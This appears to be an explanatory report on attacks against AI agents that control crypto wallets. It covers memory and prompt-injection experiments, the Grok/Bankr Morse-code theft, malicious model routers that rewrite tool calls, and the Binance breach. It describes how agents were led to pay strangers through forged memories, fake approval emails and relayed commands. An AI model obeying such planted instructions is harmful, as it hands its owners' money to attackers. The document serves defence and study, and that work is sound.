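An attacker with access to the database where an agent keeps its history can edit it to plant a false memory. It is often easier to use prompt injection, for example in an email, to make the agent save the false memory itself. The memory remains even if the user later deletes the email.

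### The ElizaOS experiments

ElizaOS, a framework for building trading agents, keeps private keys away from the language model. The model decides when to make a payment, and a plugin with access to the key signs it. Patlan and colleagues tested whether this separation was enough to protect the money.

Researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and to a wallet on Sepolia, the Ethereum test network, and told it to post and respond to replies. One reply contained a request to send 0.001 ether to "my other account", and the agent sent it. The researchers then requested a similar transfer on Ethereum's main network, and the agent sent them real ether.

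The plugin kept the key secret, as its developers intended. But the agent enforced no rule about who could order a payment, so a stranger could get one by asking for it.

The researchers next put text from X between special tags and told the model to treat anything inside them as data. This stopped the simple attack, but it failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, as did every other prompt-based defence they tried on X. ElizaOS saves successful transactions and shows them to the model when a new request arrives, so the stranger's request looked like a continuation of normal business.

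An attacker can also fabricate past conversations. In the next experiment, the attacker sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service, formatted to look like ElizaOS's own conversation records. It contained false exchanges about where to send payments and ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When another user later asked the agent on X to transfer ether, it sent the ether to the attacker's address. Unlike the first attack, this one took place on Sepolia, a test network, and involved no real money.

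The user on X had made an ordinary request and never seen the Discord message. The attack reached them because the agent used one shared memory for all its users and applications. Fewer people write to a personal agent like Maria's, but it may still save text from a stranger's email and consult that text when she asks for a payment.

In a third experiment, the researchers edited an agent's database directly, adding an instruction to replace the recipient of every future transfer. The agent then sent tokens on a test network to the attacker, although the user had given a different address. This attack needs more access, but the researchers point out that many ElizaOS agents keep their memory on online storage services, where a badly configured database could let an intruder in.

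### CrAIBench

To measure how often these attacks work, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks. The main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on them. The tasks cover basic operations such as transfers, trading, and managing digital collectibles and votes in online organisations. In one, the agent must check the price of ether and place an order that fits the recent trend. The attack is a claim that the user's security policy requires a different token.

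The researchers gave each agent the same core malicious text in two ways. In the prompt injection tests, they put it in data that the agent retrieved, inside a persuasive message that addressed the user by name. In the memory injection tests, they presented it as a record of past actions, introduced by one neutral sentence. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models tested, but memory injection still succeeded 55.1 percent of the time. Telling the agents to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction made prompt injection much less successful but helped much less against memory injection. One of the false memories was that the user had already approved the action and no confirmation was necessary.

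The 55.1 percent figure covers only what happens once a false memory is in the agent's context, because CrAIBench put it there directly. A real attacker first has to get the agent to save the memory, and the agent then has to retrieve it during a relevant task. The figure is therefore not the chance that an attacker will succeed against a real agent.

The study had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. It fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 3,000 harmless tasks and about 2,200 blockchain requests with memory attacks added. In a test of 121 memory attacks on single-step tasks, fine-tuning reduced the number of successful attacks from 103 (85.1 percent) to 2 (1.7 percent). The model also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks than before.

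That is a large improvement, but the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test. The result doesn't show how the model would handle an attacker who knew about the training and tried something different, or a longer task in which the agent has to combine information from several places. In addition, most owners use a model from a large company and can't retrain it.

### Prompt injection against current models

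The models in CrAIBench are now several generations old. Newer models resist many prompt injections, but how well they resist depends heavily on how the attacker reaches the agent.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a real server with working email and chat accounts and a Solana wallet containing a small balance. It tried 169 attacks with five goals, including sending cryptocurrency to the attacker. Between 10.7 and 29.6 percent succeeded, depending on which of five models OpenClaw used. The models included GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

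All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model. They included one request for cryptocurrency in each of three chat applications. The lowest overall success rate corresponds to 18 successful attacks, so only 3 of the 154 attacks that arrived by other routes, such as email, worked on that model. On the model with the highest rate, 35 of them worked.

The agents too readily obeyed anyone who addressed them in a group chat. Zhao and colleagues note that agent software may pass group messages to the model in a role meant for instructions. If so, a more careful model might not help much, because the software has presented the stranger's message as an instruction. Maria could avoid this attack by keeping her payment agent out of group chats.

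In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested newer models in a smaller experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each operated a simulated wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained an indirect prompt injection. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake trading pool. Opus also refused to transfer ownership of a contract or claim a fraudulent giveaway. Haiku reported that it had tried to do both, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked it.

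Both models deposited money into a fake bridge. A bridge is a service that moves assets from one blockchain to another, so users normally send it money. The attacker had put the fake bridge's address in the documentation that the agent was reading. Ghosh explains that the deposit looked the same as a legitimate one. A model can't detect this kind of fraud by looking for suspicious instructions; it needs reliable information about which bridge is genuine.

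This test suggests that capable models now reject many crude attacks, but its 20 episodes are too few to estimate how often they fail. The agents also knew they were working on a test blockchain, which may have made them more or less careful.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests direct prompt injection on a much larger scale. Uchibeke's company had run a public contest in which people tried to talk a payment agent into sending them money from a simulated bank. The study replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In contest levels where the agent was allowed to pay only one or three approved recipients, a model acting alone paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about one in 550.

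The attackers often got the agents to pay someone. In the level with the most detailed rules, the agents requested a payment in 79 percent of runs, overwhelmingly to the approved recipient. The rules allowed those payments, so they didn't count as failures in the contest. Outside the contest, though, Maria might not want her agent to pay her approved supplier twice because a stranger asked it to.

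The attacks also worked less evenly than the average of one in 550 suggests. Two of the 790 contest sessions accounted for half of the forbidden payments, and attacks with forged receipts were especially successful when the models saw the whole conversation. A criminal who found such a method could repeat it. The contestants had also written their attacks for a different agent, so the study doesn't show how well they might have done by adapting to each of the 14 models. With a separate check on each payment, none of the 69,297 runs paid a forbidden recipient. Uchibeke's company makes that check, but the study measured success by counting executed payments, not by anyone's opinion.

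An agent that asks for approval can still be exploited if the attacker can answer for the user. *I-HITL* (2026) includes a test in which an email asks an agent with a wallet to transfer a small sum. The agent typically summarises the email and asks the user whether to proceed, but the attacker has already sent another email that says yes. Approval therefore has to come through a channel that the attacker can't write to, so an inbox is a poor choice.

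### Memory injection against current models

A memory attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, retrieves it later and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each of these stages separately. They hid text in documents such as news articles and legal filings to make a model save a false fact about its user, then gave the model a new task without the document.

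The models differed most at the first stage, saving the false fact. When a model managed its own memory and the false fact was meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5 percent of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 percent. In later tasks on a related subject, the memory system retrieved it at least 94 percent of the time. Once they had it, the models acted on it in 60 to 89 percent of tests.

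The last range is the most comparable to CrAIBench's 55.1 percent, because both figures cover only cases in which the false memory has already reached the model. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they give no sign that newer models are less likely to act on false memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all three stages, using a separate program to retrieve memories, the success rate ranged from 3 to 66 percent across models for tasks related to the false memory. It was no more than 5 percent for unrelated tasks.

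Claude users may still be at risk despite Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate. When the researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on the public Claude website, 24 worked. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests, so this isn't a typical success rate, but it shows that the method works outside the laboratory.

With one optimised warning in its instructions, GPT-5.5 saved 2 percent of false action memories, down from 91.5 percent. After the attackers adapted their text to the warning, the share rose to 7 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 2.5 to 37.5 percent for Kimi K2.6.

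The success of an attack depends on the memory software as well as the model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The agent worked through a series of separate sessions on tasks such as banking or office work, and the researchers added malicious text to one tool result in the first session. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

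| Memory system | Ordinary malicious text | Text adapted to the memory system |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Mem0 extracts facts from a session before saving them, and often left out the malicious text. Graphiti nearly always saved the text but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. Neither system was safe, but both gave the attacker fewer opportunities than A-MEM, which keeps notes on each session and searches them directly.

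An agent with a long history was also harder to manipulate. In a separate test with more varied tasks, the researchers first filled the agent's memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, and the agent then followed the attacker's instruction in at most 5.3 percent of later tasks. But at least one attack succeeded in 45 percent of the runs with Memora, and one redirected payment may be enough to empty an account.

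Yang and colleagues also found that false memories can spread. When an agent acts on one, it may save a record of what it did, which makes the same action look like established practice. Maria might delete a false note about her supplier's address, but the agent could still copy the false address from its record of last month's payment. She would need to check everything the agent had saved since the attack, including records of real payments.

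### How Grok's reply became a payment order

On 4 May 2026, an X user took 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, without ever having the wallet's private key. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr had created the wallet automatically, as it did for every X account that interacted with the service. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), a Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer explained that whoever controlled the X account controlled the wallet. Most people could therefore order payments by posting. Grok's account, however, posts whatever the chatbot writes, and the chatbot answers questions from the public, so anyone who could get Grok to write a payment order could try to spend from its wallet.

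The theft had four steps:

1. Grok's wallet acquired a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique token that works like a membership card and reportedly gave the wallet wider permission to make transfers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that the attacker sent it there, while CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had found it in the wallet.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it.
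3. Grok replied in public with the decoded text, which tagged Bankr's bot and told it to send the tokens.
4. Bankr's bot treated the reply as a command from the owner of Grok's wallet and sent the tokens to the attacker.

The original post has since been deleted, so its exact wording is uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives broadly the same sequence.

Grok handled the message as text to translate, which was roughly what the user had asked for. Bankr's bot then treated the translation as an order from Grok's account, which had a funded wallet, because the bot didn't distinguish between an account quoting an order and giving one.

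Bankr was in a better position than Grok to prevent the theft, because Bankr knew which posts could move money. Training Grok to refuse suspicious requests might have worked, but Grok would have had to recognise that a harmless-looking translation could act as a command to another company's software.

0xDeployer said an earlier version of the Bankr bot ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing malicious instructions to another. The developers left that block out when they rewrote the bot. After the theft, they added a stronger one and pointed owners to a setting that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X.

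A block on Grok protects only Grok's wallet. If the X account of another company's chatbot has interacted with Bankr, it may have a wallet too, and the company may not know about it. A safer rule would be to refuse payment orders from any automated account unless its owner has deliberately turned them on.

0xDeployer said 80 percent of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker apparently kept some as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation. A payment limit or a list of approved recipients could have stopped the transfer, however convincing the message was.

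### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company paused transactions and promised to repay everyone affected. The evidence that this breach was a repeat of the Grok theft is weak, although many reports described it that way.

Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, wrote on 20 May that the attack seemed to target the interaction between Grok and Bankr's bot. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Yu Xian attributes this explanation to a reply from the bot. The bot is an AI system that answers questions in public and could have been repeating what people had written about the theft two weeks earlier, so its reply doesn't amount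 to an investigation. The Merkle also describes Morse code as part of the second attack but gives no message or transaction from that attack, so this detail may come from the first one.

The number of wallets also makes a simple repeat of the 4 May attack less likely. In that attack, the bot took money from the wallet of the account that appeared to give the order. To reach 14 users' wallets the same way, the attacker would have needed either commands from all 14 accounts or a flaw that let Grok's replies control other people's money. Either is possible, but nobody has published evidence of either.

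Some facts fit key disclosure better. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred lost the ether in a wallet linked to an AI project but saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to the Bankr account. Bitcoinist took this to suggest that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones with a new recovery phrase on a clean device, and check their computers for malware. This advice would make sense if the keys had leaked, but a careful company might also give it before it knew the cause.

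The amount lost is uncertain too. The Merkle gives a total of at least $170,000. Bitcoinist reports that some users claimed to have lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and that Yu Xian linked the attacker to three addresses holding $440,000. Those addresses could have contained money from other thefts, so the $440,000 isn't necessarily what Bankr's users lost.

Bankr doesn't appear to have published a full technical explanation since, and the right response depends on the cause. If the attacker had copied private keys, victims needed new wallets, and blocking Grok's replies would not have protected the old ones. If Bankr's bot was accepting commands from the wrong account, a new Bankr wallet would have been just as exposed until the company fixed the bot.

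## Attacks through model routers, wallet providers and internal tools

The owners of the 14 breached Bankr wallets depended on Bankr as a trusted intermediary, meaning a service that can read or change what passes between an agent, its model and its signer. Maria's agent may rely on several intermediaries at once, such as a company that hosts her signer and a service that relays requests to a language model. Attackers can run an intermediary themselves or break into an honest one, and Maria may be unable to tell the difference.

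An attacker who controls an intermediary can change the address in a payment request after the model has produced it correctly. This works even if the model would reject a false address planted in an invoice.

### Why encryption doesn't protect against a model router

A model router passes an agent's requests on to one of several language models. Developers use routers to reach many models with one key, cut costs, or switch models when one is unavailable. Some developers use them because they live in places where the model companies don't sell directly.

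*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a typical router works. The agent sends its request with a credential that the router issued. The router picks one of its own accounts with a model company, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and relays the answer. An owner can start using a router by changing one address in the agent's settings.

The agent normally encrypts its connection with TLS, the standard that also protects online banking. TLS stops outsiders from reading or altering what the two ends of a connection exchange. But when Maria enters the router's address in her settings, the router becomes one of those ends. It decrypts her agent's request, reads where to send it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the model company. The router therefore has the full text of what the agent and the model company exchange, even though both connections are secure.

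A malicious router can copy anything in the agent's context, which leads to key disclosure if a poorly written skill has printed a private key there. It can also rewrite the model's tool calls, which leads to unauthorised signing if it changes the recipient of a payment.

Training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't prevent this kind of rewriting. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an intermediary altered a well-behaved model's finished answer. The model couldn't detect the change until the next step, after the payment had been sent.

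Routers can also buy access from other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who pays a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. The reseller gets its access from a larger aggregator, which uses the routing service OpenRouter to reach the company running the model. All four can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

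### The study of 428 routers

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Your Agent Is Mine*, the first systematic study of malicious routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from online shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

The researchers opened an account with each router and used it to run a coding agent in a sandbox. They carried out every tool call the router returned and watched for suspicious connections and changes to files. As bait, they used Amazon cloud login credentials whose later use they could detect, and the private key to an Ethereum wallet containing a small balance.

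| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Router changed a tool call to run an attacker's code | 1 | 8 |
| Router did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted Amazon credential after the router saw it | 0 | 17 |
| Someone took ether with a planted private key | 0 | 1 |

The two routers in the second row are also among the eight in the first. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* reports 28 malicious routers, the sum of 9, 2 and 17, which counts these two routers twice and leaves out the theft of ether. The total also suggests that all 28 did the same thing, but a router can use a stolen cloud credential without changing an agent's commands.

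The groups may overlap further, so the total could be anywhere from 18 to 27 different routers. The lower figure assumes that every free router in the table was also involved in the misuse of an Amazon credential, which leaves only the paid one to add. Some operators may not have stolen anything, since a credential could have leaked from another router further along the chain.

The loss of ether is the result closest to Maria's situation. A private key passed through a router, and someone used it to empty a wallet holding less than $50. One case among 428 routers is a poor basis for estimating the risk to a larger balance, because a thief might ignore $50 or collect keys for months before using any. Liu and colleagues also looked for malicious commands and software packages, so their figures don't show how often routers change the recipient of a payment.

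The study probably missed some malicious routers. One of the two selective routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other acted maliciously only when the agent ran commands without approval on certain kinds of programming projects. Other routers may have had conditions the tests never met, and a router that copies a key without using it leaves nothing to observe.

Most of the routers were cheap services from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. The researchers didn't test private routers that large companies run, so the results don't apply to those. The study also doesn't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. The rate of code injection was higher among paid routers, 3.6 percent against 2 percent, but only one paid router injected code.

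### Honest routers can leak too

Liu and colleagues ran two more experiments to see how an honest router could expose its users. In one, they leaked an OpenAI key in online groups popular with router operators. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens of text, and the researchers could see traffic from more than seven sessions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

In the other, they set up badly protected routers as decoys. Other people found these and built them into their own relay services, which sent about 2 billion tokens of traffic through them. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking its owner, so a malicious operator could have taken control by altering a command. The agents' owners had configured only the first router in the chain and could not see that their traffic was reaching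 a decoy.

The 440 sessions came from people whose traffic happened to pass through insecure relays, so they don't show how many Codex users in general approve commands automatically. They also don't show how many of the 99 credentials belonged to wallets.

Teams that run their own router don't have to rely on an outside operator, but they do have to maintain it. LiteLLM is an open-source router that many teams host for their own staff. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a flaw fixed in August 2026 let anyone with a login make the router send its API keys for model companies to a server of their choice. Those keys can't sign a crypto payment, but anyone who has one may be able to use the team's account with the model company.

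### Can the agent check what comes back?

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router to test four agents, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. None of the agents checked whether a tool call matched what the model had produced. Nearly all the calls the router altered were in a format the agent would accept, although a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped some of them from doing harm.

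No major model company signed its tool calls, so the agents couldn't check whether one had been changed. The researchers propose that companies start signing them. If Maria's agent received a signed request to pay her supplier, it could verify that nobody had changed the address on the way. A signature wouldn't keep her secrets from the router, though, because the router reads what her agent sends before the model answers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers inside protected hardware, which is designed to keep even the operator from reading what passes through.

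In the meantime, an owner can restrict what the agent can do. The researchers tested a filter that allowed downloads only from approved websites and installations only of approved packages. It blocked all 1,000 simulated attacks, but also 1 percent of harmless commands. In another test, however, attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time, for example by placing their code on an approved website.

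Maria could more simply connect the agent directly to the model company. She would still have to trust that company, but there would be no routers between it and the agent. If she needs a router, she should keep private keys and recovery phrases out of anything the agent reads, and turn off automatic approval.

### How attackers reached Binance's signer

Large companies often build their own signing services, which their staff and software must be able to reach. On 29 October 2026, attackers used such a service to steal about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest crypto theft on record. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied involvement.

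Binance published an initial incident report on 3 November, which Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) quotes at length. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. He downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* cites a person familiar with the incident, who said the attackers had promoted the copy through a search advertisement. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew his role and who his colleagues were.

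In September they approached a second engineer through a real job-hunting site. Someone posing as a project director arranged two interviews, one with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. The interviewers asked him to download a coding exercise onto his work computer. The exercise contained malware that Binance's security software didn't detect.

On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June and held a token for deploying containers on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used that engineer's credentials to log in to the other machine, deployed a container and ran a script that gave them access to the wallet-signing service.

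The first money left at 20:05 UTC. In four minutes, five wallets sent out 233 million XRP tokens worth about $296 million. Bitcoin worth $1.47 billion followed at 20:20. Most of the theft took about 20 minutes, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*.

No one has reported that the wallets' private keys leaked. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs notes that the attackers emptied wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary signed transfers, and concludes that Binance's own system signed them. The theft therefore combined key disclosure, because the attackers stole engineers' credentials, with unauthorised signing, because they apparently never saw the wallet keys.

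### The delegation that outlasted the shutdown

On Ethereum, the attackers used the signer to create a delegation, a limited and revocable right to act for an account, and gave it to a contract they had written. Ordinary accounts have been able to delegate to contracts since an upgrade in May 2025, known as EIP-7702. After the owner signs once, the contract can make many transfers without another signature.

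The attackers targeted Binance 14, a wallet that pays out customers' withdrawals. An authorisation works only if it carries the wallet's current running number, and this wallet was so busy that the number kept changing. Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* reports that the attackers had the signer produce 50 authorisations with different numbers.

Setting up the delegation moved no money and cost about $15 in network fees, according to The Straits Times' *Hackers paid US$15 to drain US$2.5b from Binance in one hit*. Three and a half minutes later, the contract took about $2.5 billion in a single transaction, including 167,464 ether and more than 60 kinds of token.

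Binance suspended withdrawals, but this stopped only its own systems from sending money. The delegation was recorded on Ethereum and remained valid until Binance signed a transaction to remove it. Customers' deposits kept arriving in the wallet, and the attackers emptied it four more times. Binance had no procedure for revoking a delegation and had to create one during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first.

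The delegation doesn't explain all the later losses. A second wave of thefts hit the Avalanche and Polygon blockchains at about 23:05. Protos reports that the attackers used ordinary transfers there. They may still have had access to the signer, or they may have used signatures they obtained earlier. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic puts the total taken through the delegation at about $3.6 billion, but that includes $823 million from another Binance account. Protos found that at least one of Binance's other Ethereum wallets lost its money without a delegation.

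Protos calls the delegation mainly a convenience, since the attackers could already get transfers signed. That seems right for the first few minutes. The delegation became more important once Binance started shutting things down, because the attackers could now take money from Binance 14 without the signer. If Maria's agent signed a delegation for a thief, it would stay in force even after she switched off both the agent and the signer. She would have to revoke it on the blockchain, as she would a token allowance, or keep new money out of the account.

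Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the stolen money, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Stablecoin issuers such as Tether and Circle helped freeze the funds, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

### What Binance hasn't explained about the AI tool

There is no report that a third-party skill caused the Binance theft. The tampered Homebrew was an ordinary software installer, even though the engineer wanted it for an AI coding tool, and the malware in September came with a programming exercise. There is also no report that a wallet-connected agent made the payments.

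Binance hasn't named the coding tool the engineer was looking for, as The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) notes. More importantly, it hasn't identified the internal AI tool or explained how the attackers used it to take over two computers, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*.

Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" could describe several failures. The tool might have been an agent with permission to run commands on employees' machines, in which case anyone who could instruct it could run commands there too. The attackers might have used prompt injection, or altered the tool to deliver malware to the engineers who used it. Even a tool that only answered questions about Binance's systems could have helped them find which people and machines to target. Each failure would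 need a different fix, so the case shows that an internal AI tool helped attackers reach a signer but offers little guidance on how to build a safer one.

Will Dormann, a security analyst, objected to Binance's description of the malware as "0-day", a term for software flaws that nobody has had a chance to fix. In his view, attackers had simply persuaded two employees to download and run malware. Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, wrote that a theft of this size "means serious security failures occurred". One clear failure was that a token that could deploy software near the signing service was left on the computer of an engineer whom attackers had already targeted.

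### A breach that didn't reach the wallets

Privy, which provides wallets for other companies' applications, had a much less serious breach in August 2026. On 6 August, it learned of a security incident at Metabase, a service it used for analytics and customer support. The company's *Post mortem on August 6th, 2026 Metabase security incident* (2026) reports that the attacker obtained email addresses of Privy's customers and their users, and a small amount of other information that developers had stored.

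Four days after learning of the incident, Privy reported that the attacker hadn't reached its wallets or login systems, because the wallets run on separate hardware. The company cut off Metabase's access and replaced the credentials for the connection. This is Privy's own account, but it's plausible because an analytics service has no need to request signatures.

Privy's attacker broke into Metabase, a supplier with no route to the signer, while Binance's attackers spent months looking for employees who had one. The Metabase incident therefore doesn't show how well Privy's wallet systems would withstand a campaign like the one against Binance. But it shows the benefit of giving a supplier only the data it needs. Metabase couldn't read or change payment requests, so it wasn't a trusted intermediary for the wallets.

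Even so, a thief could use the stolen addresses. Privy warned customers to expect fraudulent emails, and the Binance attackers got little more from their first intrusion than an engineer's role and his colleagues' names. If Maria's address were on such a list, a thief would know that she probably had a crypto wallet and where to send a false invoice, which her agent might open before she did.

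## Checking skills before and after installation

Maria can read a skill before she installs it, although she can't look inside a model router. There is little public evidence that people read skills first. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that 78 percent of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment. Automated scanners do most of the checking instead, and they vary in what they can find.

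### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Which account published the skill, and sometimes who owns the account | Whether the owner is honest and careful, or has lost control of the account |
| Malware signatures | That a file matches known malware | New malware, and anything outside the skill's own files |
| Code analysis | That a script can run commands, read credentials or contact a server | Whether the skill has a good reason to do so |
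| A language model's reading of the instructions | Whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose | What happens when the skill runs |
| Trial run in a sandbox | What the skill did during that run | What it would do at another time or on another computer |

Nearly every skill on ClawHub names an owner, but even a trustworthy owner can publish a risky skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku devices that a known OpenClaw maintainer published. ClawHub marked it suspicious because it also accepted commands through Telegram without properly disclosing this or making clear who could send them.

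Signature checks work well on known malware. When VirusTotal (2026) examined a program that one skill led Mac users to download, 16 antivirus engines recognised it as malicious. But the program was not in the skill's own files, so a signature check of those files alone would not have found it.

Code analysis raises many false alarms because honest and dishonest skills often do the same things. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a scan of its own library of skills for research agents produced critical warnings about 11 skills. Eight of these openly listed a credential they needed. The library's maintainers had already found that the scanner regularly reported credential theft when a skill was only using its own API key to contact its own service.

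A language model can consider a skill's purpose, but it may have to rely on the author's explanation. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a script in Anthropic's official Office skills that would look alarming in a stranger's skill. The script probably just works around a restriction in Anthropic's own sandbox, as its description suggests. The model in Cisco's scanner relied on that explanation and rated the risk as low. The rating was probably right, but the scanner could not independently check it.

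In a trial run, the scanner observes what the skill does. Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, offers a free service that has a live agent use the skill in a sandbox containing fake credentials. The service records which websites the skill contacts, what it installs and which files it opens. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate kind of check but say it is expensive to run on a whole registry. Anyone testing a wallet skill this way should also give it an account with nothing worth stealing.

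### Why a scanner needs both the text and the code

Scanners and human reviewers looking for leaked keys both have to read a skill's text and code together. A script that copies files to a server is normal in a backup skill, but is probably meant for theft in a skill that shows token prices.

ClawHub's own data shows that a skill's actions are weak evidence of whether it is harmful unless their purpose is known. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, examined a 31 May snapshot of 67,453 skills. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, warned that data might be leaving the computer in 2.9 percent of the skills the registry classified as clean and 3.9 percent of those it classified as suspicious.

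Ordinary code checkers also miss harmful instructions written in prose. Liu and colleagues tested three of them on 100 skills, half of which were vulnerable. The tools found between 58 and 68 percent of the vulnerable skills but none of the prompt injections. SkillScan, which the researchers had built for *Agent Skills in the Wild*, reads both text and code. It found 82 percent of the vulnerable skills and 79 percent of the prompt injections, although the researchers had also defined what counted as a vulnerability.

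Scanners that examine different things often disagree. At least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills in Koc and colleagues' data, but all three flagged only 468. The disagreement doesn't show which scanner was right, so Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scan results.

The reviewers decided whether each skill raised a concern that a person should look into. Of the skills that did, ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged 61 percent, VirusTotal 25 percent and code analysis 22 percent. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, 24 percent raised such a concern.

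This comparison is a little unfair because VirusTotal looks mainly for malware and wouldn't be expected to detect privacy problems. The percentages also describe a pool of 276 skills that hadn't changed since March, not the whole registry. Even so, they are a good reason not to treat an unflagged skill as approved.

### How often is an alarm right?

SkillScan's reported results sound much better. It found 82.5 percent of the vulnerable skills (its recall), and 86.7 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision).

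Human reviewers had judged 63 of the 200 skills in the test set to be vulnerable. SkillScan flagged 60 skills, 52 of them correctly. The other eight were false alarms, a rate of 5.8 percent among the 137 harmless skills. Four of those eight were legitimate security tools.

Vulnerable skills made up 31.5 percent of the test set because the researchers deliberately included extra skills that the scanner had flagged. They also counted careless mistakes as vulnerabilities, such as installing other software without specifying a version. Skills written to steal are much rarer, and rarity has a large effect on precision. If *p* is the share of skills that have the problem, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

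$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{r \times p}{r \times p + f \times (1-p)}$$

If a scanner with SkillScan's error rates checked 10,000 skills, 100 of which had the problem it looks for, it would find about 83 of them. It would also raise 578 false alarms among the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

| Share of skills with the problem | Correct alarms per 10,000 skills | False alarms per 10,000 skills | Share of alarms that are right |
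|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5%, as in the test set | 2,600 | 400 | 86.7% |
| 1% | 83 | 578 | 12.5% |
| 0.3% | 25 | 582 | 4.1% |

The last row is close to the share of skills that ClawHub's automated review considered malicious at the end of May.

These calculations only illustrate how well SkillScan might find skills that steal, because nobody has shown that its error rates would be the same if it looked only for malicious skills. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from just eight mistakes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 percent. In the 1 percent example, 22 percent of alarms would be correct if the rate were 3 percent, and 7 percent if it were 11 percent.

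The researchers also ran 25 skills that SkillScan had flagged as severe with high confidence. They confirmed malicious behaviour in 18, found three to be harmless and couldn't decide about four. Most of these flags were correct, but the result is little evidence of how accurate SkillScan's weaker flags are.

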